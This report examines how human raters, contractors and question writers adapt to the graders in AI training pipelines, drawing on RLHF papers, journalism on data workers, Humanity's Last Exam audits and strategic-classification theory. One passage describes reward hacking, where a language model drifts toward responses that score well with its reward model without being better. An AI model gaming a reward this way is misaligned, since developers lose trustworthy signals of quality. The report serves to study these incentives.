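# How human raters, contractors and authors adapt to the models that grade their work

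## Who produces the data and what grades them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of their fluency from text that people wrote for other purposes. Developers then shape the models' behaviour with data that people produce for training, usually for pay. Some of these people compare two answers and pick the better one. Others write sample answers, hard questions or marking criteria. In this report, *producer* means any of these people, as well as users whose chats a developer collects and authors whose web pages it collects. A *rater* is a producer who compares or scores outputs instead of writing them. A *grader* is whatever decides whether a producer gets paid, stays on the project or has their work included in the data. It may be a colleague, a written rule or, increasingly, another model.

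People who produce data notice what their graders reward. A rater who loses work for disagreeing with a hidden answer key has reason to try to match the key, and may pay less attention to the two answers being compared. If enough raters do this, the data will reflect the grader as well as human judgment, and the next model will learn from both. Researchers have run few direct experiments on raters adapting to a model that grades them, so much of what we can say about it comes from theory or from related kinds of work.

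### How a choice becomes a reward

Most of the research on paid judgments concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in five steps:

1. Someone writes a prompt: a question or an instruction.
2. The language model produces two responses to it.
3. A rater reads both and picks the better one.
4. The developer collects thousands of such choices and trains a second model on them, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Higher numbers go to responses that people would probably prefer.
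5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its responses earn higher numbers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied this recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model learned from these comparisons across about 33,000 prompts. A penalty for drifting far from the starting model kept the last step from over-optimising the reward. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

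The steps can also repeat. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave their raters newly trained models roughly every week and trained again on the new choices. Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train on the choices directly, but Coyne points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that these methods depend on the raters just as much.

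To get from choices to numbers, reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The percentage depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

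Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Picking B also makes training pull the two scores towards each other. The formula has no term for why the rater picked B, so a guess at what the grader wants has the same effect on the scores as a considered judgment.

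Bai and colleagues compared the formula with choices held back from training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data matched it closely, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. The scores are therefore informative about raters' choices, at least for responses like those the raters saw.

### The people and their graders

The people doing this work have changed since 2022. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees. The data company Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means roughly "their new job is teaching AI to replace them". The feature follows a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred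 people writing questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training.

Such people are in demand because some work can't yet be tested automatically. A model can practise programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether the code runs. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis, so AI companies are paying professionals to write one. Katya's criteria were meant to be used as a grader of this kind.

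What grades a producer depends mostly on what that person submits:

| Producer | Submits | Typical graders |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Choices between responses, or scores | Gold questions; agreement with other raters; agreement with a reward model |
| Contractor who writes | Prompts and sample answers | A human reviewer; a language-model check |
| Expert question writer | Hard questions, ideal answers, criteria | Human reviewers; a gate such as "the current model must fail this question" |
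| User of a chatbot | Conversations, occasional choices | Filters applied later, such as a cap on prompts per user |
| Author | Posts, articles, code | Readers' votes; automated quality filters |

A gold question is a task whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with ordinary tasks to check the rater. Gold questions suit factual work, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference questions often have no correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert checking also performs poorly for preference data, because raters differ from one another and the quality of the finished model is a noisy, indirect sign of any rater's care. The paper proposes checking whether a rater's judgments are consistent with each other.

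More commonly, projects compare raters with their colleagues. *Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 15% of its samples because the raters, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on a preferred output. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes 29 professional raters who work in independent pairs and must reach 90% agreement. When a pair disagrees, they discuss the case and settle it by the written guidelines rather than personal judgment. Unresolved cases go up through two operations teams to the algorithm developers.

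A reward model can end up grading human raters almost unnoticed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) took its gold questions from comparisons where a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%, so a rater whose answer differed from the model's got the question wrong.

In other setups, a writer's question counts only if the current model fails it. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, includes questions selected because GPT-3 did badly on them. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated their comparison without those questions, their model's lead over GPT-3 shrank by a couple of percentage points. Even when the questions are sound, selecting them this way skews the data toward one model's weaknesses.

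Producers often have to guess how their work is graded. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure under workers' lack of control over their work.

### How developers have picked raters

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate raters largely by how often they agreed with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, hoping for 6 or above. Finally, they said which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. Those who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same vendors who had not taken the test.

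Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping that diversity and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for light checking. They reviewed the roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. Apart from banning a few for very poor work, they did not filter workers by the quality of their choices. They later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

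These policies give a worker different things to aim at. A candidate for OpenAI's team did best by predicting what the researchers would say. Someone who wanted to stay on Anthropic's project needed lively conversations, and the clicks that trained the reward model mattered much less. (That is a reading of the incentives; neither paper set out to measure whether workers acted on them.)

Whether predicting the grader is a fault depends on the rater's role. Coyne reads OpenAI's pipeline as asking raters to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so a rater who learns to think like the designers is doing the job well. On Coyne's reading, Anthropic's pipeline instead treats raters as independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful, and ratings that echo the views of whoever requested them provide very little such evidence.

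Outsiders can't easily tell how the big developers choose raters now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families and found that most of the detail came from the early reports. OpenAI's documents on GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about hiring or screening.

Academic projects disclose more, and at least one has used a language model as the first screen. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) paid crowdworkers about $20 an hour to work through maths problems or draft documents with an AI assistant and then rate it. After each batch, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to flag low-quality submissions, and the first author read the rest for spammers it had missed. They removed substandard work and barred the workers responsible, about 6% of the total. The study also used GPT-4o to simulate users and measured how closely they resembled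 these same workers. GPT-4o therefore helped select the people it was compared with. This is probably harmless when only 6% are barred, but it would matter more if the model's assessment set everyone's pay.

### Four ways to respond

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made a point about British monetary policy that gave Goodhart's law its name: a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A grader's score is a measure of good work, but it is also a target for anyone whose income depends on it.

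The simplest way for raters to adapt is to do less work, such as by reading only the first lines of each answer before choosing one. Paying by the task rewards this. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on a platform where they could pay by the hour, but workers on the faster, per-task platform supplied most of the data.

Some raters copy an answer that takes almost no effort to get, typically one from a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors lost their jobs over this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), however, let its raters consult search engines and leading language models. The full procedure improved the reward model by 3.2 points, while written notes on each comparison, without the tools, improved it by 1.1. The problem seems to be accepting a model's answer without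 judging it, rather than using a model at all.

A rater can also conform to the grader while working hard. For example, she might read every word of two answers and think the shorter one is better, but pick the longer one because her last three disagreements with the consensus were all about short answers.

Raters may misreport their opinions to steer the trained model, even when doing so doesn't affect their pay. Suppose three raters score how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer trains the model towards the average. Two say 4. The third believes 6 is right but reports 10, which brings the average to 6.

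*Improvement* is a change that raises the score by making the work better, as when a writer learns that reviewers reject unsupported claims and starts checking facts. *Gaming* is a change that raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Honest error is one of several things that can look like gaming in the data. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. They may have trusted the links. But a rater who knew that nobody was checking links, and skipped them to save time, would have made the same choices, so choices alone cannot always separate a mistake from a shortcut. Changing the grader helps, because a sincere mistake should persist after the change, while a shortcut aimed at the old grader should not.

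Raters often disagree. In cases where two people used the same assistant on the same maths problem, Dou and colleagues found that their ratings differed 85% of the time, and in over half of cases they were more than a point apart on a ten-point scale. This can happen without cheating, because the two people had different conversations and wanted different things from a tutor. A grader that treats every departure from the majority as carelessness will penalize some of its most attentive raters.

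Reward hacking is something the AI does. During reinforcement learning, a language model can drift towards responses that score well with the reward model but are no better. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. The two sets of scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the scores from the reward model used in training were higher. The raters had made their choices before the run began, so no change in human behaviour could explain the gap.

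## Documented cases of producers working to the grader

Evidence about how people adapt to their graders comes from leaked instructions, interviews, fieldwork, audits of finished datasets and a few small studies of crowdworkers. Interviewees can explain why they took a shortcut, but researchers can't tell from interviews how many others did the same. An auditor can count the errors in a dataset without learning what caused them.

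### Copying from a chatbot

Cox's account of the dismissals on OpenAI projects draws on internal documents, interviews with three contractors and what one of them presented as a termination letter. One contractor said using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". The projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. On one of them, Project Lily, hundreds of people read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate its replies, checking for instance that it doesn't flatter the user too much.

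Other contractors check submissions for signs of AI use. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI (such as many em dashes) and work that comes back very fast. They must judge the overall pattern rather than any one clue, and must not use AI themselves, even Grammarly or machine translation. AI-detection tools are also banned as unreliable, so reviewers rely on their own impressions rather than on statistics. They must also keep their reasons to themselves, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for".

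That rule makes sense only if managers expect contractors to adapt once they know the signs. It also means that someone who writes quickly and uses many dashes may never learn that these habits counted against her. Contractors often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. But Cox doesn't report that anyone checked these judgments against work of known origin, so we can't tell how many honest people the reviewers have wrongly flagged.

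The contractor with the letter admitted using AI, saying they "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which two of the three worked for, told Cox that its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. People have fairly clearly lost work for using AI, but the number is unknown. The closest thing to an estimate is one contractor's "tons", in a group of thousands.

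A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described picking answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the model. The same person doubted that this made much difference, with hundreds of others rating too. A rough estimate using the Bradley-Terry formula suggests that one saboteur among hundreds would hardly matter, but that a tenth of the workforce would noticeably shrink the reward gap between answers. Suppose 80% of conscientious raters prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If a tenth of the raters start choosing at random, A's share drops to 77% and the gap to 1.21. If they instead always pick the answer they think is worse, the share drops to 74% and the gap to 1.05.

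Some early measurements of how often crowdworkers use chatbots date from the summer of 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. The researchers told workers in the instructions that someone would inspect some of the summaries by hand, but didn't mention AI.

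The researchers trained a classifier to tell older, human-written summaries from ones that ChatGPT had produced for the same task. It was right on 99% of the examples held back from training. They then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It flagged 21 (46%) with the cutoff at a 50% probability of being synthetic, and 15 (33%) with the cutoff at 98%. They also checked it against keystroke records, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labeled all five as human-written. With only 46 summaries, the estimated shares are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval at the 98% cutoff ran from 20% to 45%.

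A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), gave the same summarizing task to 168 workers on the platform Prolific and estimated that about a third had used a language model. Three weeks later, the researchers split another 720 workers into nine groups, varying whether they asked people not to use AI and whether they made copying difficult. The estimate was 27.6% with no request and no obstacle. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image reduced it to 15.9%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had no clear effect. Of the 31 workers who left near-certain traces of AI use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page or an implausibly quick finish, only 11 admitted it.

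The synthetic summaries kept 40.1% of the keywords carrying essential information, compared with 31.2% for the human ones, but they were also much more similar to one another. A grader that counted keywords would have correctly scored them higher for content. That score would not have helped a requester who wanted to know how people summarise, which was the purpose of the original study that the task came from. Directly asking workers not to use AI also reduced keyword retention by 6.2% among summaries that the classifier labelled human.

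Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating AI use with cheating, and workers in the two surveys that gave no instructions about AI broke no stated rule. The percentages the researchers reported are now out of date. They noted at the time that new tools could read images, so turning the text into a picture would stop few people from using AI in 2026.

### Meeting the client's number

The most important number in Chinese annotation firms is the client's accuracy target. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that projects typically require an overall accuracy above 95%. A worker it calls Zimo, who had been both an annotator and a reviewer, said that some clients set 98% and others 99%, and that accuracy simply meant meeting their requirements. The study draws on 16 formal interviews and Zhang's nine weeks as an intern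 in an annotation centre. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on nine months of fieldwork. It uses the term *performative accuracy* for accuracy that people have to construct and display, often by smoothing over ambiguity in the data.

Labels go through several rounds of checking to reach the target. Annotators submit them to reviewers, who return the batch if they find several errors or think it falls short. Quality inspectors then check the batches that reviewers pass. The client's own inspectors check the data next, and sometimes run algorithms on it to see whether a model performs well enough with it. If a batch fails, it goes back to the firm, or the project itself fails. Managers enforce the standard with pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining.

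A high target for agreement with reviewers changes how people judge. Suppose 90% of a project's items are clear and 10% are borderline, and the reviewers' decisions on the borderline items look like coin flips to anyone who sees only the data. An annotator who judges every item for herself will agree with the reviewers on all the clear items and half the borderline ones, or 95% overall. To reach 98%, she has to match them on eight in ten borderline items. She might manage that by learning the reviewers' habits, since studying the data more closely won't help.

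Zhang and colleagues observed something similar, with machines in place of reviewers. Machine outputs influenced workers' decisions and sometimes overrode them, because people often treated the outputs as possible arbiters of the truth. Workers also had to adapt how they thought and keep their frustration to themselves. The fieldwork doesn't include a count of changed labels or a comparison with labels from people who hadn't seen the machine's answer. It also covers voice recognition and computer vision as well as generative AI, and an annotator may be right to defer to a machine more often about a word in a recording than about which of two essays is better.

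Similar pressure exists outside China. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent part of the summer of 2022 in two annotation centres in India, where managers measured tasks, hours and quality, and clients largely decided which measures mattered. They concluded that this encouraged annotators to behave more like machines and left them little room for their own judgment, which is a problem for a developer who is paying for that judgment.

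### Questions that had to beat a model

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for language models made up of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, first tried each question on several leading models. It went on to human review only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper.

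The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 got past the models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that later stages left 6,000 candidates and then the 2,500 public questions, with a further set kept private.

A contributor can beat such a gate with a hard question or a wrong answer. If the models answer correctly but the contributor's answer is mistaken, the gate counts the models as having failed. Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields had to catch these errors, and each question got one to three reviews before a final round of approval. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

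That figure comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. Its staff noticed mistakes while testing their agents on the chemistry and biology questions. They then audited the text-only questions in those subjects, using human experts and AI-assisted analysis, and found that published research directly conflicted with 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test.

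The organisers replied in a revised preprint that their own check of a health-focused subset had found expert disagreement of about 18%, which is still high for a test whose answers were supposed to be unambiguous. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to make an answer count as doubtful, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore reflect how many experts had to object.

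Later checks have found problems elsewhere in the test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the official answer to a question about metal fatigue assumed a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would lose the mark. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorted the faults in the answers by type, and plain incorrectness made up 89.4% of the faults in mathematics, 71.4% in chemistry and 97.2% in biology and medicine. In one medical case, the official answer placed the damage causing an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brain.

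The errors alone don't show whether the prizes tempted people to submit bad questions, because removing the questions that models answer correctly would raise the share of honest mistakes anyway. Suppose 5% of drafted questions have a wrong answer, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones and never repeat an author's mistake. Out of 1,000 drafts, 950 are sound, and 190 of those get past the models, along with all 50 faulty ones. The reviewers then receive 240 questions, of which 21% are wrong, even though nobody tried to cheat. Isolating the effect of the incentives would require comparing these questions with others that the same people wrote with no prize and no model to beat.

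Commercial data companies use the same kind of gate, and one worker has described what she did to get through it. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. (The 凤凰网 feature about Katya is a Chinese translation of this article.) AI labs sometimes want only tasks that their models can't yet do, so data companies ask for "stumpers", requests that will make the model fail. A retail specialist was trying to write requests for dashboards that models would fail, while the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her work and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded AI-written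 and, if so, had the chatbot make the wording more human.

She had to satisfy two graders, a model that had to fail and a company that had banned AI. Her prompts may well have been difficult, but the client was paying to learn where its model falls short of a retail expert's needs, and some of what it got was a chatbot's prediction of what chatbots would get wrong. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But it describes the whole sequence, including the motive, which the audits of Humanity's Last Exam could not do.

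### Short deadlines and unclear rules

Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that the demands grew and the time and pay shrank as a project went on. Katya's third project at Mercor was nearly identical to the first, except that she also had to stump the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up. In one Slack channel, a worker asked how long that evening's tasks would last, and another asked whether there would be time to sleep. When nobody answered, they swapped tips on staying awake.

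A former television writer, whom Dzieza calls Chris, worked with software called Insightful recording his activity to the second. Time it classed as unproductive could be deducted from his pay. Sometimes a colleague would mention exceeding the time limit on a tricky task and be gone by the next day. Chris started reading his instructions with the tracker off so that he would appear to work faster. If he still ran over the limit, he turned the tracker off and finished the work unpaid.

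This is gaming, but it harmed Chris himself. It may have harmed his colleagues too, because if managers set time limits from such records, every hidden hour makes the next cut look reasonable. The timings would also be useless to a developer who later wanted to know how much care went into each answer.

The companies say they need the monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating by using AI. Staff at data companies described removing AI-generated work as a constant battle. Their concern is reasonable, because the companies sell human expertise. But workers told Dzieza that AI became more tempting as the pressure grew, and tighter monitoring is part of that pressure.

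Raters in the United States report similar conditions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. Many companies give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who got one felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Respondents' median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they got paid for that time. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The survey recorded what workers thought of the time estimates but did not measure how accurate their work was.

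Such conditions could produce the behaviour that reviewers look for, even in raters who don't intend to deceive. A rater who has four minutes for a task that needs seven has to skim part of it. Someone without training in the subject may ask a chatbot to explain it, or go by whatever the reviewers accepted last time. If the rules are vague, a rater may break one without knowing it. More time or clearer instructions might help these raters, but a harsher penalty would do little.

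Low pay can't be the whole explanation, though. bianet reports that specialists earn $150 an hour or more in work that is just as insecure. For them, being dropped from a project is a bigger loss than any single deduction.

### Which graders were models

In the stumping tasks, the grader was a model, and a question could go forward only if the model failed to answer it correctly. This was true both for contributors to Humanity's Last Exam and for Dzieza's retail specialist. The commercial stumpers were made for training, whereas the exam is a test, so its errors distort what we believe about models more than they distort the models themselves. At the Chinese firms, people did most of the checking, and clients' algorithms were sometimes added at the end.

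The remaining cases are similar, but none shows people adapting to a model that graded their work. Human reviewers, who were told not to use AI, judged the contractors on OpenAI's projects. The Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers faced only a possible manual inspection, and the classifier was applied after they had finished. The Insightful software measured Chris's hours and typing rather than the quality of his scripts. Cox doesn't mention a grader in the case of the self-described saboteur.

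None of these cases involves a rater who learned which answers a reward model scores highly and started choosing them to keep the job. The closest is the deference to machine outputs that Zhang and colleagues saw, in work where the machine was often used as a reference for labels rather than to judge preferences.

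## Working out a producer's best response to a grader

To predict whether raters on a new project will learn to match its reward model, a developer has to work out what the grader rewards and how much effort it takes to produce. Together these determine the producer's *best response* to the grader, which is the submission that brings the most reward net of effort. Computer scientists study such responses under the name *strategic classification*. Their usual examples are borrowers and university applicants, but the same calculation applies to a contractor writing to meet a pass mark.

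### Reaching a pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may change what Jury sees, at a cost known to both. Jury wants its decisions to match what Contestant deserved before the change. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books to decide admissions. Parents can then buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances.

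In a data pipeline, Jury is the developer and Contestant is the producer. Write $x$ for the honest submission, $y$ for the one the producer hands in, $c(x,y)$ for the cost of turning one into the other and $v$ for what passing is worth. If $f(y)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the best response is the $y$ that maximises

$$v\,f(y) - c(x,y)$$

Points beyond the pass mark earn nothing, so the producer can find the answer in three steps:

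1. If the honest submission passes, leave it alone.
2. If it fails, find the cheapest change that would make it pass.
3. Make that change if it costs no more than passing is worth.

Before publishing a rule, the developer can work through the same steps for each candidate and pick the one that gives the best decisions once everyone has responded.

Suppose a language model scores written answers, and every answer that reaches the pass mark earns its writer $4. The developer wants to accept work that honestly deserves a 7 or more. Writers can also pad an answer with extra headings and caveats, and each point they gain this way costs them $1 of their time. If the pass mark is 7, a writer whose honest work scores 3 needs four more points. These cost $4, exactly what passing is worth, so everyone whose honest score is at least 3 passes. (Hardt and colleagues assume that someone who would only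 break even doesn't bother. The example assumes that they do, which matters only for exact ties.)

Raising the pass mark to 11 restores the intended cutoff. A writer at 7 can just afford the four extra points needed to pass, while a writer at 6 would have to spend $5 to earn $4. But a writer at 8, who used to pass without spending anything, must now spend $3 padding work that was already good enough.

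The table shows what happens in between for 100 writers, ten at each whole score from 1 to 10. Padding can raise a score above 10.

| Pass mark | Lowest honest score that passes | Correct decisions | Average padding cost for writers who deserve to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 60% | $0 |
| 8 | 4 | 70% | $0.25 |
| 9 | 5 | 80% | $0.75 |
| 10 | 6 | 90% | $1.50 |
| 11 | 7 | 100% | $2.50 |

Each extra point on the pass mark corrects ten more decisions, and each costs the deserving writers more than the one before.

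The same trade-off appears with other numbers. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define *social burden* as the average, over all deserving people, of the least each would have to spend to pass. Assuming that it costs more to look more deserving and nothing to look less so, they prove that any rule more accurate than the naive cut-off (the best one if nobody changed anything) also puts a higher burden on deserving people. Earlier work had mostly recommended the most accurate rule, which here is a mark of 11. Milli and colleagues argue that an institution that properly counted the burden would usually settle between the two extremes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) builds this compromise into training with a penalty that the designer can adjust.

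The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some of the writers work in their second language and padding costs them $2 a point. With the mark at 11, a writer in this group whose honest score is 8 would have to spend $6 to earn $4, so she drops out, though her work is as good as that of a native speaker who passes by spending $3. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap in burden between two such groups widens as the mark rises. It also widens if padding costs everyone the same but deserving members of one group tend to start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, they found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs.

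A developer who looks at what people spend could easily miss the problem. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) uses a measure of this kind, counting only the effort that deserving people actually put in. By that measure, the second-language writers look better off, at an average of $1.50 each against $2.50 for the others, because half of them have given up.

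Chatbots make this worse by making padding cheaper. If a point costs ten cents instead of a dollar, $4 buys forty points, and the developer has to raise the mark to 47 to keep out a writer whose honest work scores 6. Deserving writers then spend an average of $3.85 each, more than when padding was expensive, because the writer at the cut-off still has to spend the full $4 and each point of honest quality above that now saves only ten cents. Few real scoring scales go as high as 47. If the scale stops at 10, the developer can't set the mark any higher than that, and even a writer at 1 can reach it for 90 cents.

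People may also ask a chatbot what to do rather than work it out themselves, as the retail specialist did when she wanted prompts that a model would fail. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulates people who take such advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 about hiring, loans and school admissions, and compares that advice with what the theory predicts. Before publishing a grader, a developer could ask current chatbots how to respond to it and see some of the advice its producers are likely to get.

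### Finding out what changes cost

In the game, both players know the cost of every change, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for choosing a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, roughly the cost of the new state minus that of the old one, as with books. For arbitrary costs, they showed that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as one case of a broader problem, in which deploying any predictive model changes the data it is applied to, and concludes that finding the best rule is intractable in general there too.

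A rough estimate of the costs may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer loses money by, for example, removing the link the message was meant to spread. They allowed for errors in the costs and in the amount of gaming. Their classifier still did better than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming.

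Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how hard it is for people to change their phone habits. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people in Kenya used their phones, much as digital lenders do when deciding whom to lend to. Then they offered randomly chosen participants money to change one habit, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's call lengths varied, were also harder to change than simple averages.

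A developer could run the same experiment on writers by randomly assigning some to receive a small bonus for longer answers and others a bonus for more citations, then measuring how much each group changes its answers. If a bonus of a few cents doubles a feature, the grader shouldn't give that feature much weight, however well it predicted quality before anyone was paid for it.

### Rewarding improvement

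Padding is one of several ways to raise a score, and an evaluator usually wants some kinds of effort and not others. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) starts from this preference and models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The actions raise various measured features. The evaluator sees the features but not the actions, and can influence the person's choices only through the rule that turns features into a score.

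Take a grader that scores answers separately for accuracy and for detail, then adds the two with weights $w_a$ and $w_d$. Checking facts takes three minutes for each point of accuracy. Padding takes one minute for each point of detail. A minute of checking therefore adds $w_a/3$ to the total, a minute of padding adds $w_d$, and the writer will check facts only if

$$w_a > 3\,w_d$$

With weights of 2 and 1, an hour of checking earns 40 and an hour of padding earns 60, so the writer pads, even though the developer has officially made accuracy twice as important. With weights of 4 and 1, an hour of checking earns 80, so the writer checks instead. A writer who only needs a pass mark makes the same comparison, because she wants to reach it as quickly as possible.

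The weights can do this only because checking and padding raise different features. If inventing a citation took a third as long as checking one and raised the accuracy score just as much, no choice of weights would help. The developer would need a grader that could distinguish invented citations from checked ones.

Kleinberg and Raghavan give a less obvious case, in which honest effort can still be the best strategy even though cheating raises each feature faster. A student has a test and some homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. If the teacher weights the two equally, studying earns 4 points an hour and cheating earns 3. Assuming each extra hour adds the same number of points, studying remains the better choice as long as neither weight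 is more than double the other, so a student graded only on the test would cheat.

Whether any weights can work depends on how long it would take to fake the results of an hour's honest effort. Here the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying to get the same marks, which is more than an hour in total, so some weights can work. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, faking the results would take only 48 minutes. The student could use the remaining 12 to raise the marks further, so no rule that rewards higher marks could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when faking the results is no faster than honest effort, a weighted sum is enough to draw out the effort the evaluator wants.

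This gives grader designers a reason to look for pairs of measures that careful work satisfies together. A reward model's score and a reviewer's check of the sources might be such a pair. Fluent padding raises the score, and a pile of real but irrelevant links might satisfy the reviewer, but a writer who understands the topic may do well on both at once. Writers may not fully understand the grader, or know which of their actions affect which features. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people with this partial understanding and to pass-or-fail decisions.

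### Telling causes from symptoms

The fact-checking example assumed that checking improves answers and padding doesn't. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that most of the difficulty lies in telling improvement from gaming. They treat the distinction as causal, depending on whether a response to the grader raises the thing being measured or only the score.

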